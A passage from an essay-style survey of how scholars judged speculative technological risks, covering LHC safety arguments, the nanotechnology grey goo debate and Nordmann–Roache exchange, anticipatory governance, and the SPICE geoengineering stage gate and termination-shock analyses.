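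Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in its safety case were only one in 10,000, then the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody should assume so low a value without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% absurdly high for the destruction of the Earth, even without relying on the safety report, but the report gives no argument for a particular value for this probability.

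Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Without a plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described a mechanism, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI by arguing that worries about tiny probabilities are beside the point, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster, many of them from surveys, are far from tiny. Model uncertainty applies to probabilistic risk assessments of AI as much as to physics, and it can also push a high estimate down.

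The most practical way to reduce model uncertainty is to add arguments that do not share the same weak points. Ord and colleagues credit the LHC black hole study with doing this. The study gives three arguments: black holes should evaporate; stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth; and stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to be a threat or have already destroyed dense stars. The Earth would be in danger only if all three failed. They are not fully independent, though, because the physics that predicts evaporation is closely related to the physics by which a black hole would lose its charge.

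Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. Kent had asked for something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Kent observed that in everyday research scientists reasonably ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, so someone must be assigned to take it seriously.

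## Nanotechnology and the objection to speculative ethics

Kent thought scientists paid too little attention to unlikely catastrophes, but many scholars in the debate over nanotechnology came to the opposite view. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. Its most famous danger was a robot too small to see that would copy itself until it had consumed every living thing. Nobody has built one, and the scare helped prompt a broader argument that ethicists waste their effort when they debate technologies that do not exist.

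### The rise and fall of grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. Since an assembler could build almost anything, it could build another assembler. Drexler calculated that if each copy took 1,000 seconds, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first.

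Outside a laboratory, replicators could use anything alive as raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that tough replicators might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

It reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products could copy themselves, and small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Two years later Michael Crichton used the idea in his novel *Prey*. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, the novel features swarms of tiny flying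 robots that infect people and cause them to melt.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that assemblers could not work. He wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Real fingers, he argued, would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a single reaction and too sticky to let go of what they carried. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, and enzymes already do precise chemistry without them.

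The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) presented the exchange as a dispute over a fundamental question. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, Smalley now agreed that an assembler could use something like an enzyme. But Smalley added that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make, and Drexler answered that the proposed machines would not depend on enzymes. They never agreed. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's design since its detailed publication a dozen years earlier. This is weak evidence that the design would work, because the same is true of many machines that nobody knows how to build. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council was probably closest to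 the truth in concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing could achieve.

Drexler dropped the scenario in 2004, for a reason unrelated to Smalley's. In a technical paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix concluded that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with nanoscale parts fixed inside it, could do the manufacturing, so nobody would have a reason to take on the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. That June, in the newspaper article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", while noting that physical law does not forbid it. Drexler saw a greater danger in what people would deliberately do with powerful new technologies, especially in military and economic competition. Drexler still thought it would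 have been irresponsible to describe the benefits in 1986 without the risks, but regretted choosing such a catchy name.

### What governments studied instead

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The academies were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens.

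A substance that is harmless in bulk may be harmful as very fine particles, partly because much more of its surface is exposed. A one-centimetre cube has a surface area of six square centimetres, but cutting it into ten-nanometre cubes increases the total to 600 square metres. Particles this small may also enter cells that larger ones cannot. The academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that nobody release them to clean up polluted land or water until researchers knew more.

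President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston 2010) lists the act's four provisions on society. The act set up a programme of research on nanotechnology's social effects and required the large research centres of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to address them. It also called for scientists to bring social concerns into their research, and for regular public input into decisions. Brundage told Beckstead that scholars of science and society had influenced the act, some by testifying to Congress.

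NSF first planned a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society with about $13 million. It then split the money, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. Arizona State had proposed four research themes and had to drop two of them, equity and environmental health and safety. It kept human enhancement, a much more speculative subject, but other programmes did pay for work on toxicity. Bosso (2024) contrasts nanotechnology with the synthetic pesticides developed after the Second World War, which had no comparable government-funded safety research.

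### Nordmann's argument against "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that much of the ethics of nanotechnology rested on a trick of language. His main target was the debate over human enhancement, in which ethicists argued about immortality and machines that read minds. He criticised opponents of these technologies as much as supporters, because both sides treated them as though they were on their way. His argument has three steps, which he illustrates with research on ageing:

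1. **A true conditional.** If people could ever stop ageing, then they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Someone can accept this without thinking that anyone will ever stop ageing.
2. **The "if" drops out.** The writer goes on to discuss the treatment as though it were coming, and the question seems to need an answer now.
3. **A demand on the present.** Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed in time becomes complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support it, however remote success may be.

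Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He does not attribute the accusation in the last step to anyone, so it shows where such reasoning could lead rather than what his opponents had said. His other examples are closer to real texts. One is the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen. The speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate it might approach natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that progress in operating a spelling device was not progress towards reading thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. He was right about the difference, since later speech implants decode the brain's attempts to move the mouth. By 2023, however, such implants were producing more than 60 words a minute, so the forecast was too early but not unreasonable.

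Nordmann also objected that some writers shifted the burden of proof. People who warn about climate change have to produce evidence that it is real. Bostrom, by contrast, had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took this to mean that anything not proved impossible deserves to be taken seriously, and compared this reasoning to that of creationists who claim equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. This is unfair to Bostrom, who asked only that people consider the possibility. But Nordmann was right that not knowing that something is impossible doesn't establish how likely it is.

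These errors matter, he argues, because ethical concern is a scarce resource. Debates about mind-reading drew attention away from deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already altered patients' movements and moods. Talk of molecular manufacturing likewise overshadowed the new materials coming out of laboratories, even though plastics, once a new material themselves, had mattered as much as almost any invention of the twentieth century. Drexler would have agreed that concern is scarce. In a chapter on accidents from an earlier book, hosted by the Foresight Institute, he and two co-authors warn that concern for long-term problems is limited and must not be "squandered on problems that are trivial or illusory".

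Nordmann accepted the use of imaginary technologies in philosophy, where they can help people work out what they value. For policy, he proposed asking why people today should accept a particular promise about the future. If a vision of the future is the stated reason for currently funded research, ethicists should examine it, whether or not it will come true. This test may cover more visions than he expected. The New Atlantis claimed that when American lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind. If so, Drexler's vision helped justify public spending, and ethicists had good reason to examine it.

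### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Nordmann in 2008. She thought the issue of speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists and scientists should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, which sometimes means studying an unlikely scenario. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for it even when it is very improbable. Restricting debate to current problems would also leave scientists without ethical guidance on where their work should go. On this view, ethicists who work only on current problems have to justify that priority too.

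Suppose a chemical already in use will kill 1,000 people, while an imagined technology has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 from the chemical and 10,000 from the technology. The technology is therefore ten times as important by expected deaths, though it would barely deserve attention if judged by likelihood alone.

Roache also noted that people's estimates of an event's probability depend partly on whether they want it to happen and whether it seems familiar and controllable. A rule that admits only "credible" scenarios would therefore tend to exclude unfamiliar ones, whatever their real probability.

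The calculation needs a probability, however. If the chance in the example were one in 10 million, the expected deaths from the technology would fall to ten, and the chemical would matter far more. In 1986 nobody could say which figure was nearer the truth for grey goo. Eline de Jong (2025) raises this problem with treating the effects of an immature technology as risks at all in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, though she accepts that a large enough potential impact may justify attention to unlikely scenarios. A sensible calculation would also include how much good the attention could do. Even if the stakes of grey goo were enormous, an ethicist in the 1990s had no working design to examine and no laboratory to advise.

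De Jong proposes changing the questions as a technology matures. Early on, ethicists would study who is promoting a vision of the technology and what values that vision contains. They would turn to detailed consequences once they knew more about what the technology could do. This suits many inventions, but some harms require preparation before the technology works. De Jong gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects today's communications. Making the computers adaptable would not solve this, because the danger comes from their central capability.

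Roache's argument is therefore stronger in principle, since Nordmann gives no good reason to ignore the size of the stakes. But Nordmann's warning still applies to anyone who does the calculation, because they can easily start with a probability that is little more than a guess and, a few pages later, treat the result as a finding.

### Anticipatory governance at Arizona State

David Guston, who led the Arizona centre, offered a way to think about the future without relying on a single prediction. Before Nordmann and Roache wrote, he and Daniel Sarewitz had outlined the method as real-time technology assessment, in which social scientists study a technology while scientists are still developing it (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002). At Arizona this grew into anticipatory governance, which Guston defines as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is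 still possible". He also wanted to widen a debate that often offered only two choices, to go ahead with the research or to ban it. The options in between include licences, liability rules, treaties, safety standards and codes of conduct.

The centre combined foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight meant writing several plausible futures for people to discuss. Engagement brought in members of the public, and integration had social scientists work alongside scientists in their laboratories. Guston argues that each activity depends on the others. For instance, the public needs scenarios to discuss, and laboratory scientists need to hear what the public values.

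In one project, a laboratory was designing a tabletop device that would scan a little blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before the patient had any symptoms. The centre held a workshop with the researchers to develop scenarios of how people might use it. The designers of such a device can still influence matters such as whether it looks for diseases that doctors cannot treat, and whether the results go to a doctor or straight to the patient. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work after the workshop. He also describes a project that trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty studies inside laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia. He says that scientists typically became more reflective and changed some of their practices.

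The largest exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, which brought together ordinary citizens at six places across the United States. They discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement, which Nordmann had just described as a distraction. Guston thinks the forum showed that a representative group of citizens can reach discerning judgements about an emerging technology. The forum had no direct role in influencing policy, and he asks who would run one that did.

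This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes mainly from the centre's own director, who does not say in detail what the diagnostics researchers changed or whether patients benefited. Guston acknowledges that the methods needed refining, that the NSF programme funding them was due to end, that scientists and officials would have to change their attitudes, and that nobody had found the incentives or political support to make that happen. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he accepts that the approach may not be a complete solution.

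European researchers on a nanotechnology project that ran from 2006 to 2009 found a further problem. They described the prevailing style of responsible development as a "conversational mode", in which everybody could speak but no decision followed that would leave some people worse off and others better off. Groups that never have to make decisions can easily avoid their hardest disagreements. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, repeat the researchers' criticism as a warning to people now working on quantum technology.

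Anticipatory governance answers Nordmann's objection fairly well, because a team that compares several futures is less likely to mistake one of them for fact. It answers Roache less fully. The Arizona centre chose scenarios for their plausibility, and Guston suggests that plausibility might complement or even replace probability. Plausibility helps a team decide what to discuss, but not how much effort an unlikely disaster deserves compared with a likely nuisance.

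### Grey goo as evidence about other dangers

The grey goo scenario faded because nobody had built an assembler and because Drexler found a design that made replicators unnecessary. Both reasons are specific to molecular manufacturing, so they are very little help in judging whether a different technology is dangerous. According to Brundage, many scholars of responsible innovation took the episode as a cautionary tale, but at most it adds one more case to the record of feared disasters that did not happen.

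The nanotechnology case is also weak evidence for the claim that fear of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Grey goo was most famous between 2000 and 2004, the same years in which the British academies took up nanoparticles and Congress passed the act. The publicity may have drawn attention to present harms or away from them, since nobody knows how much toxicity research governments would have funded without it. Drexler complained that grey goo had made it harder to discuss other dangers, such as new weapons, because researchers who wanted to dissociate their work from the idea denied that molecular manufacturing was possible at all.

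In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that complaints about hype and neglected current harms, now common in the debate over AI, were also made against nanotechnology ethics. He replies that whether work on one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question, and that future harms may be more serious than current ones. He thinks early ethical work is most useful when progress is fast, when discoveries reach users quickly, when the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and when people can influence those outcomes. Molecular manufacturing in 2004 clearly met only the third condition. Lazar argues that AI is progressing fast, that its possible outcomes range just as widely, and that people can influence them. He also argues, with some qualification, that AI discoveries reach users quickly, since companies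 can send a new model to billions of people in a software update.

Lazar limits speculation to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from existing technology and institutions. He thinks imagining systems beyond it is usually a poor use of time. He suspects that AI capable of transforming every part of society lies within it, because such AI would probably resemble current systems and come from the companies that now lead the field. The history of nanotechnology cannot settle whether he is right. Shelley-Egan and De Jong warn against overstating how new a technology is, but they also describe a "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a development as a repeat of old concerns. Treating AI as another grey goo without comparing the two technologies would be an example.

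Nordmann's test gives a clearer answer for AI than it did for assemblers. Some AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and they are already spending money on it. Lazar suggests starting from such stated aims and asking whether the public should support them. For instance, a company that promises a "safe" superintelligence should be able to say how citizens would keep democratic control over it. Ethicists can ask the company about this without predicting whether it will succeed.

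## A geoengineering experiment and the stage gate

In 2010 British research councils funded a project on cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. As a test, the project's engineers wanted to pump about two bathtubs of water up a hose hanging from a balloon. The main funder, the research council EPSRC, required the test to pass a stage gate, which is a review held before a project's next phase may begin. The test never took place. Scholars of responsible innovation helped to run the review, while catastrophic risk researchers studied the same technology separately and asked different questions.

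### The planned test

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur dioxide formed a haze in the stratosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for about two years. Aircraft or balloons might produce the same effect if they kept releasing particles. This would be a form of geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale manipulation of the environment to counteract climate change. Methods that reflect sunlight are called solar geoengineering. They don't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

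The British project was called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, or SPICE. Its researchers, from four universities, studied which particles might work, how to get them into the stratosphere and what they would do to the climate. One delivery method was a 20-kilometre pipe hanging from a giant balloon. The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* describes a planned test of a smaller version, with a one-kilometre hose and a helium balloon, so engineers could see how both behaved in different weather.

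The test would have released 150 litres of pure water over a deserted field. Matt Watson, the University of Bristol volcano scientist who led SPICE, wrote in *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (Science Media Centre, 2012) that it was hard to imagine "a more environmentally benign experiment".

Environmental groups objected anyway, arguing in an open letter to the minister responsible for climate policy that the test would distract from cutting emissions and suggest that Britain was not negotiating on climate change in good faith (quoted in Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013, *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*). Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* describes a petition demanding that the government allow no other field trials of geoengineering equipment without an international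 consensus.

*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) helps to explain the objections, drawing on 29 later interviews (12 with people from environmental and humanitarian groups, 11 with scientists and six with others) and a workshop with 15 participants. There was surprisingly wide agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was contentious and needed more discussion. One person said that "it was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". Many feared that a working delivery system would bring deployment closer. The organisers had chosen people likely to be critical but constructive, so the interviews do not show how common these concerns were.

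Nanotechnology had so many possible uses that people had found it hard to discuss what the research was for. Geoengineering, by contrast, is defined by its purpose, which made SPICE easier to discuss and to oppose. Stilgoe and his two co-authors compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from around the same time. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not present it that way, and it attracted less attention.

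### The five criteria

EPSRC and its partner councils held back the money for the test until an independent panel had reviewed it. According to slides published by the National Academies, the panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from a civil society group and two social scientists. The panel could recommend that the test go ahead, with or without conditions, but the research councils made the decision. It met in June 2011 and judged the team's work against five criteria.

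| Criterion | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks of the test, can manage them, and the risks are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned | More work needed, including a communication plan for people living near the site |
| The team has described future applications and effects, and has a way to review them as new information arrives | More work needed, including a continuing review of risks, ethics and social effects |
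| The team has ways to understand the views of the public and of interested groups | Public workshops done, but the team still had to consult interested groups |

The first two criteria are close to what an ordinary safety review would cover, and SPICE passed both. University ethics committees had approved it too, provided it was safe and legal. The other three criteria, which concerned what the test might lead to and who had a say in it, delayed the test.

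Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo conclude that a threshold based on physical effects would not have settled the dispute over SPICE. The policy scholar Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith had proposed banning geoengineering experiments above one level of environmental effect and exempting those below a much lower level from special control. (AI developers later adopted thresholds based instead on what a model can do.) SPICE would have fallen far below the lower limit, yet it still caused a controversy. This is a good argument against treating small experiments as automatically uncontroversial, but E-PEACE suggests that researchers can avoid rules based on purpose by describing the purpose differently.

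### What the public workshops found

The panel had evidence from the first public engagement study on stratospheric particles, which the research councils had commissioned for the review. Nick Pidgeon's team ran day-and-a-half workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, with 32 participants in all. Recruiters approached people in public places and invited them to discuss "societal responses to climate change" without mentioning geoengineering, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to come.

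On the first day, participants discussed climate change and four kinds of geoengineering, two that would remove carbon dioxide from the air and two that would reflect sunlight. The organisers avoided describing any of them as natural or as an emergency measure, because this might have influenced people's opinions. Participants then went home and explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day they heard about the SPICE test for the first time, wrote their own questions and put them to one of its engineers.

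Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. They saw this as a stopgap that left the cause of warming in place. They also worried about harm to countries that had not chosen to use it, and doubted that governments would ever agree on how to control it. They accepted the test on the condition that it was safe, the team was open about it, and work on international rules was under way.

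Some of their questions were about safety, such as whether the gas in the balloon could burn. Others challenged the order of the research. One participant thought the test might waste money, because nobody yet knew whether the particles would work, and if they didn't, nobody would need a way to deliver them. This is a reasonable criticism of the project's design, and a safety review would probably have missed it.

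The thirty-two participants came from three British cities and cannot represent everyone geoengineering might affect. Pidgeon and colleagues call for similar work in developing countries, where the effects could be extreme. They also acknowledge that people who know little about a subject may accept the organisers' framing. The review panel nevertheless told the SPICE team to use the workshop findings in its communication plan. It also asked for the continuing review of ethics and social effects, partly because participants had kept asking what would come next.

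### Postponement, patent and cancellation

The test was due in October 2011. Shortly before then, EPSRC postponed it so the team could do the further work, including the interviews with interested groups. The team was still waiting for approval when a patent application became an issue.

Cressey's *Canceled*, a May 2012 report for *Nature*, explains how the patent application created a possible conflict of interest. SPICE began at a "sandpit", a workshop where researchers devise projects together and a group of mentors helps decide which to recommend for funding. One mentor, the engineer Peter Davidson, had applied for a patent on equipment for carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names two SPICE engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, as his co-applicants. The three filed the application before the SPICE proposal existed.

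Davidson said he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE and that EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property. Another mentor, Tim Kruger, knew Davidson was looking at commercial opportunities but did not know about the patent application, and was unhappy to learn of it later. Watson wrote that the project team heard the details only a year into the project. The research councils began an external investigation, though nobody accused the applicants of acting improperly. Hunt said that patents were completely normal in engineering and that any income would go to climate-related charities.

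In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Its members and colleagues gave different reasons:

- Watson cited the lack of international rules, the patent application, and the time needed to discuss both. The results would become less useful as the project neared its end, so another delay would amount to cancellation.
- Hunt told the Science Media Centre that EPSRC had "taken a very long time" and that the team had had enough of waiting.
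- Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the sandpit, pointed out that the test had never cleared the stage gate, which was reason enough to postpone it.
- Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent.

These accounts are compatible. The stage gate delayed the test, and the patent made a further delay likely. But the panel never rejected the test, and none of its five criteria covered who would own the technology. Some workshop participants had been suspicious of commercial involvement without knowing about the patent application, so ownership would have been an obvious criterion to add. The rest of SPICE continued, including the climate modelling, and the engineers flew kites to study how wind affects a tether.

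### The four dimensions in practice

In *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) used SPICE to work out the framework's four dimensions. As Fondazione Bassetti (2013) notes in a summary of the paper, they had worked alongside the project, so they were partly assessing a process they had helped to shape.

The panel put anticipation into practice by asking the team to keep a "living document" on the risks, ethics and social effects of SPICE and of solar geoengineering generally. Inclusion consisted of the three public workshops and the later interviews.

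Reflexivity, in which researchers examine their own assumptions, is harder to observe. The clearest sign is that Watson said even a harmless small-scale model felt "somewhat premature", though many colleagues disagreed. Watson and Kirsty Kuo, a Cambridge engineer on the project, also later wrote with Stilgoe about the danger that research like theirs might commit society to one technology. Responsiveness came mainly from the research councils, which withheld the money, postponed the test and asked for specific further work.

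This last step sets SPICE apart from much of the earlier work on nanotechnology, where researchers had complained that conversations led to no decision. The panel's advice mattered because the research councils controlled the budget. Jane Long of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory praised the cancellation as good judgement. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's report on geoengineering, also supported it but regretted losing a chance to find out whether the equipment worked. He doubted it would, and a failed test might have removed one option from the debate.

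### Termination shock

Catastrophic risk researchers were much more interested in what might happen decades after full deployment than in the balloon. Greenhouse gases would keep building up while the haze reflected sunlight. If the injections suddenly stopped, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere and the warming they had prevented would arrive quickly. This rapid warming is known as termination shock.

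Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2 °C per decade after a halt, roughly ten times the rate of warming when they wrote. They thought that a functioning society would have a strong incentive to prevent this, so they asked what could stop the injections against everyone's wishes. Their scenario has four steps:

1. Climate change causes enough damage that countries begin injecting particles.
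2. The injections hold temperatures steady while emissions continue, so the hidden warming grows.
3. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster causes a collapse so severe that nobody can continue the injections.
4. Temperatures rise rapidly, and the survivors of the first disaster face a second.

The survivors would probably depend on farming with little fuel or fertiliser. People have lived that way for most of history, but in a fairly stable climate. If conditions changed every few years, farmers might not know what to plant or have the right seeds, and the climate scientists who could advise them might be gone. Baum and colleagues could not rule out the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, or even human extinction. They stress that their sketch is exploratory and that almost nothing is known about how a collapsed society would cope.

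A programme run by a broad coalition could be more dangerous in one respect than one run by a single country against international opposition. The single country might soon have to stop, before its programme had masked much warming. The coalition's programme would be harder to interrupt, but it could be masking far more warming by the time something did interrupt it.

Baum and colleagues then turned the scenario into a decision rule. They assumed that the aim should be to minimise the probability of permanently losing advanced civilisation, which is close to Bostrom's maxipok rule. Society should use the particles only if

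P(permanent loss | geoengineering) < P(permanent loss | no geoengineering)

For example, suppose that a collapse severe enough to stop the injections has a 1% chance. Without geoengineering, the survivors would have a 10% chance of never recovering, and the sudden warming would raise this to 30%. Geoengineering would then add 1% × 20% = 0.2 percentage points of risk. It would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 0.2 points by preventing a climate catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The rule also leaves out smaller harms, such as changes in rainfall that ruin one region's farmers.

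### Parker and Irvine's reply

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argued that most earlier work had described how bad a termination shock would be and ignored how likely it was. They found that a shock would occur only if the cooling was large, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer.

The first condition allows modest use. About half of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within a decade, so if people will accept at most 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, a programme could offset about 0.4 °C and still stop at any time. Under the second condition, even a large programme could end safely if it were phased out slowly, although at 0.2 °C per decade this would take 50 years for each degree of cooling.

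The third condition gives people time to respond. Particles leave the stratosphere gradually, and the fraction remaining after t years is about e^(−t). About 98% would remain after a week, 92% after a month, and half after just over eight months. The oceans and land also warm slowly. If terrorists attacked the aircraft, for example, any country with spare equipment would have several months to resume the injections.

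Parker and Irvine also calculated how poor the world would have to become before it could no longer afford to continue. They assumed a first-year cost of $50 billion, above the highest estimate then available. World output, about $62 trillion in their figures, would have to fall by more than 90%, to about $5 trillion, before this cost exceeded 1% of it. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Baum and colleagues had likewise judged that neither world war would have been enough to stop a broad coalition, so the two papers' conclusions differ less than their titles suggest.

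The calculation shows only that survivors could afford the injections. A large programme would also need hundreds of aircraft, working airfields, fuel and trained crews. A nuclear war could destroy these, or the governments that organise them, without reducing output by 90%. Parker and Irvine accept that spare equipment would not help in a truly global catastrophe, but argue that a collapse would also interrupt farming and healthcare, so geoengineering is not unique in making a disaster worse. This is true, but societies already depend on farming, and they can still choose whether to depend on geoengineering.

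They also admit that people do not always take sensible precautions, citing the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident. On balance they make a good case that an intact world could avoid termination shock fairly easily. Their case is much weaker for a world that has already collapsed, the scenario that worried Baum and colleagues. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, still treat the particles as a catastrophic risk that needs rigorous study. Kemp and Tang have called this kind of danger "latent risk", meaning one that lies dormant until conditions change.

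### Questions that each group missed

The SPICE review covered who wanted the technology, who might profit from it and who should decide. It did not examine how a deployed system might fail in a global disaster such as a nuclear war. Workshop participants asked whether solar geoengineering was reversible, and Pidgeon and colleagues mention the danger of sudden warming, but none of the five criteria required the team to analyse that danger. The panel was reviewing an experiment that involved only 150 litres of water, so it had little reason to ask for a study of global disasters.

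Baum and colleagues do ask about this, but say much less about how the world would come to depend on the particles. In their scenario, worsening climate damage leads to the decision to deploy. They discuss political opposition mostly as something that might interrupt the injections. They do not ask whether the people most exposed to side effects would have agreed to them, or whether early research funding and patents might make deployment more likely.

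Parker and Irvine come closest to connecting the two sets of questions. They found that if several countries could run the injections, no single country could end them. This makes termination shock less likely, but it also means that a poor country might be unable to stop a programme that was causing it drought. The people interviewed about SPICE feared that research would lead to deployment. If deployment would also be hard to reverse, they had good reason to want the debate early.

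### Trials, companies and bans since SPICE

Harvard researchers planned the next prominent experiment, SCoPEx, which would eventually have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust into the stratosphere. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people, objected along with environmental groups. Harvard's independent advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

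Britain has since returned to outdoor research. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk projects, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate. The programme planned five small outdoor trials, including ones to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it and to brighten clouds with sea-salt spray. A Cambridge team planned to send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring it back without releasing any. ARIA required a published environmental assessment and consultation with local people before any outdoor trial. It also appointed an independent oversight committee, whose members include Shuchi Talati, founder of DSG, a nonprofit that works on fair decision-making about solar geoengineering.

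Private companies can avoid such conditions because they do not need public grants. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits". In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, which operates in the United States and Israel and is developing its own particles, raised $60 million from investors in 2025.

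Some American states have banned geoengineering outright, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Some support for the bans came from people who believe the false "chemtrails" theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the population. Tennessee's law prohibits releasing chemicals with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Like the critics of SPICE, the state's lawmakers were concerned with the purpose of a release and not only its size. But the ban doesn't let a panel review a small experiment and allow it under conditions.

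### Has anyone used the stage gate again?

No later geoengineering trial seems to have gone through the same procedure, in which a public funder withholds money for an experiment until an independent panel has judged it against published criteria, including public views. Parts of the procedure have spread, though. Harvard's committee gave independent advice on whether a flight should go ahead, although the university had set it up for its own project. ARIA's conditions are closer to the original procedure, because the agency both funds the trials and decides what researchers must do first.

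Scientific societies have also adopted similar principles. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) describes five from the American Geophysical Union, including public participation, transparency about funding, and independent review. These would have covered the SPICE patent better than the original criteria did. However, they are guidance for researchers and funders, and the union cannot stop an experiment that violates them. The Natural Environment Research Council, which helped fund SPICE, has since commissioned another public dialogue on solar geoengineering research. According to UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, the organisers selected participants partly for their differing attitudes to climate change.

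The SPICE review was meant to be one of a series. A diagram in the slides from the National Academies shows several gates, with investment growing between them. At the later gates, reviewers could have asked about termination shock before a large programme became hard to stop. SPICE never got past the gate for its water test, so nobody learned whether a panel could still halt the work once much more money depended on it.

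## Recombinant DNA, mirror life and research that scientists stopped

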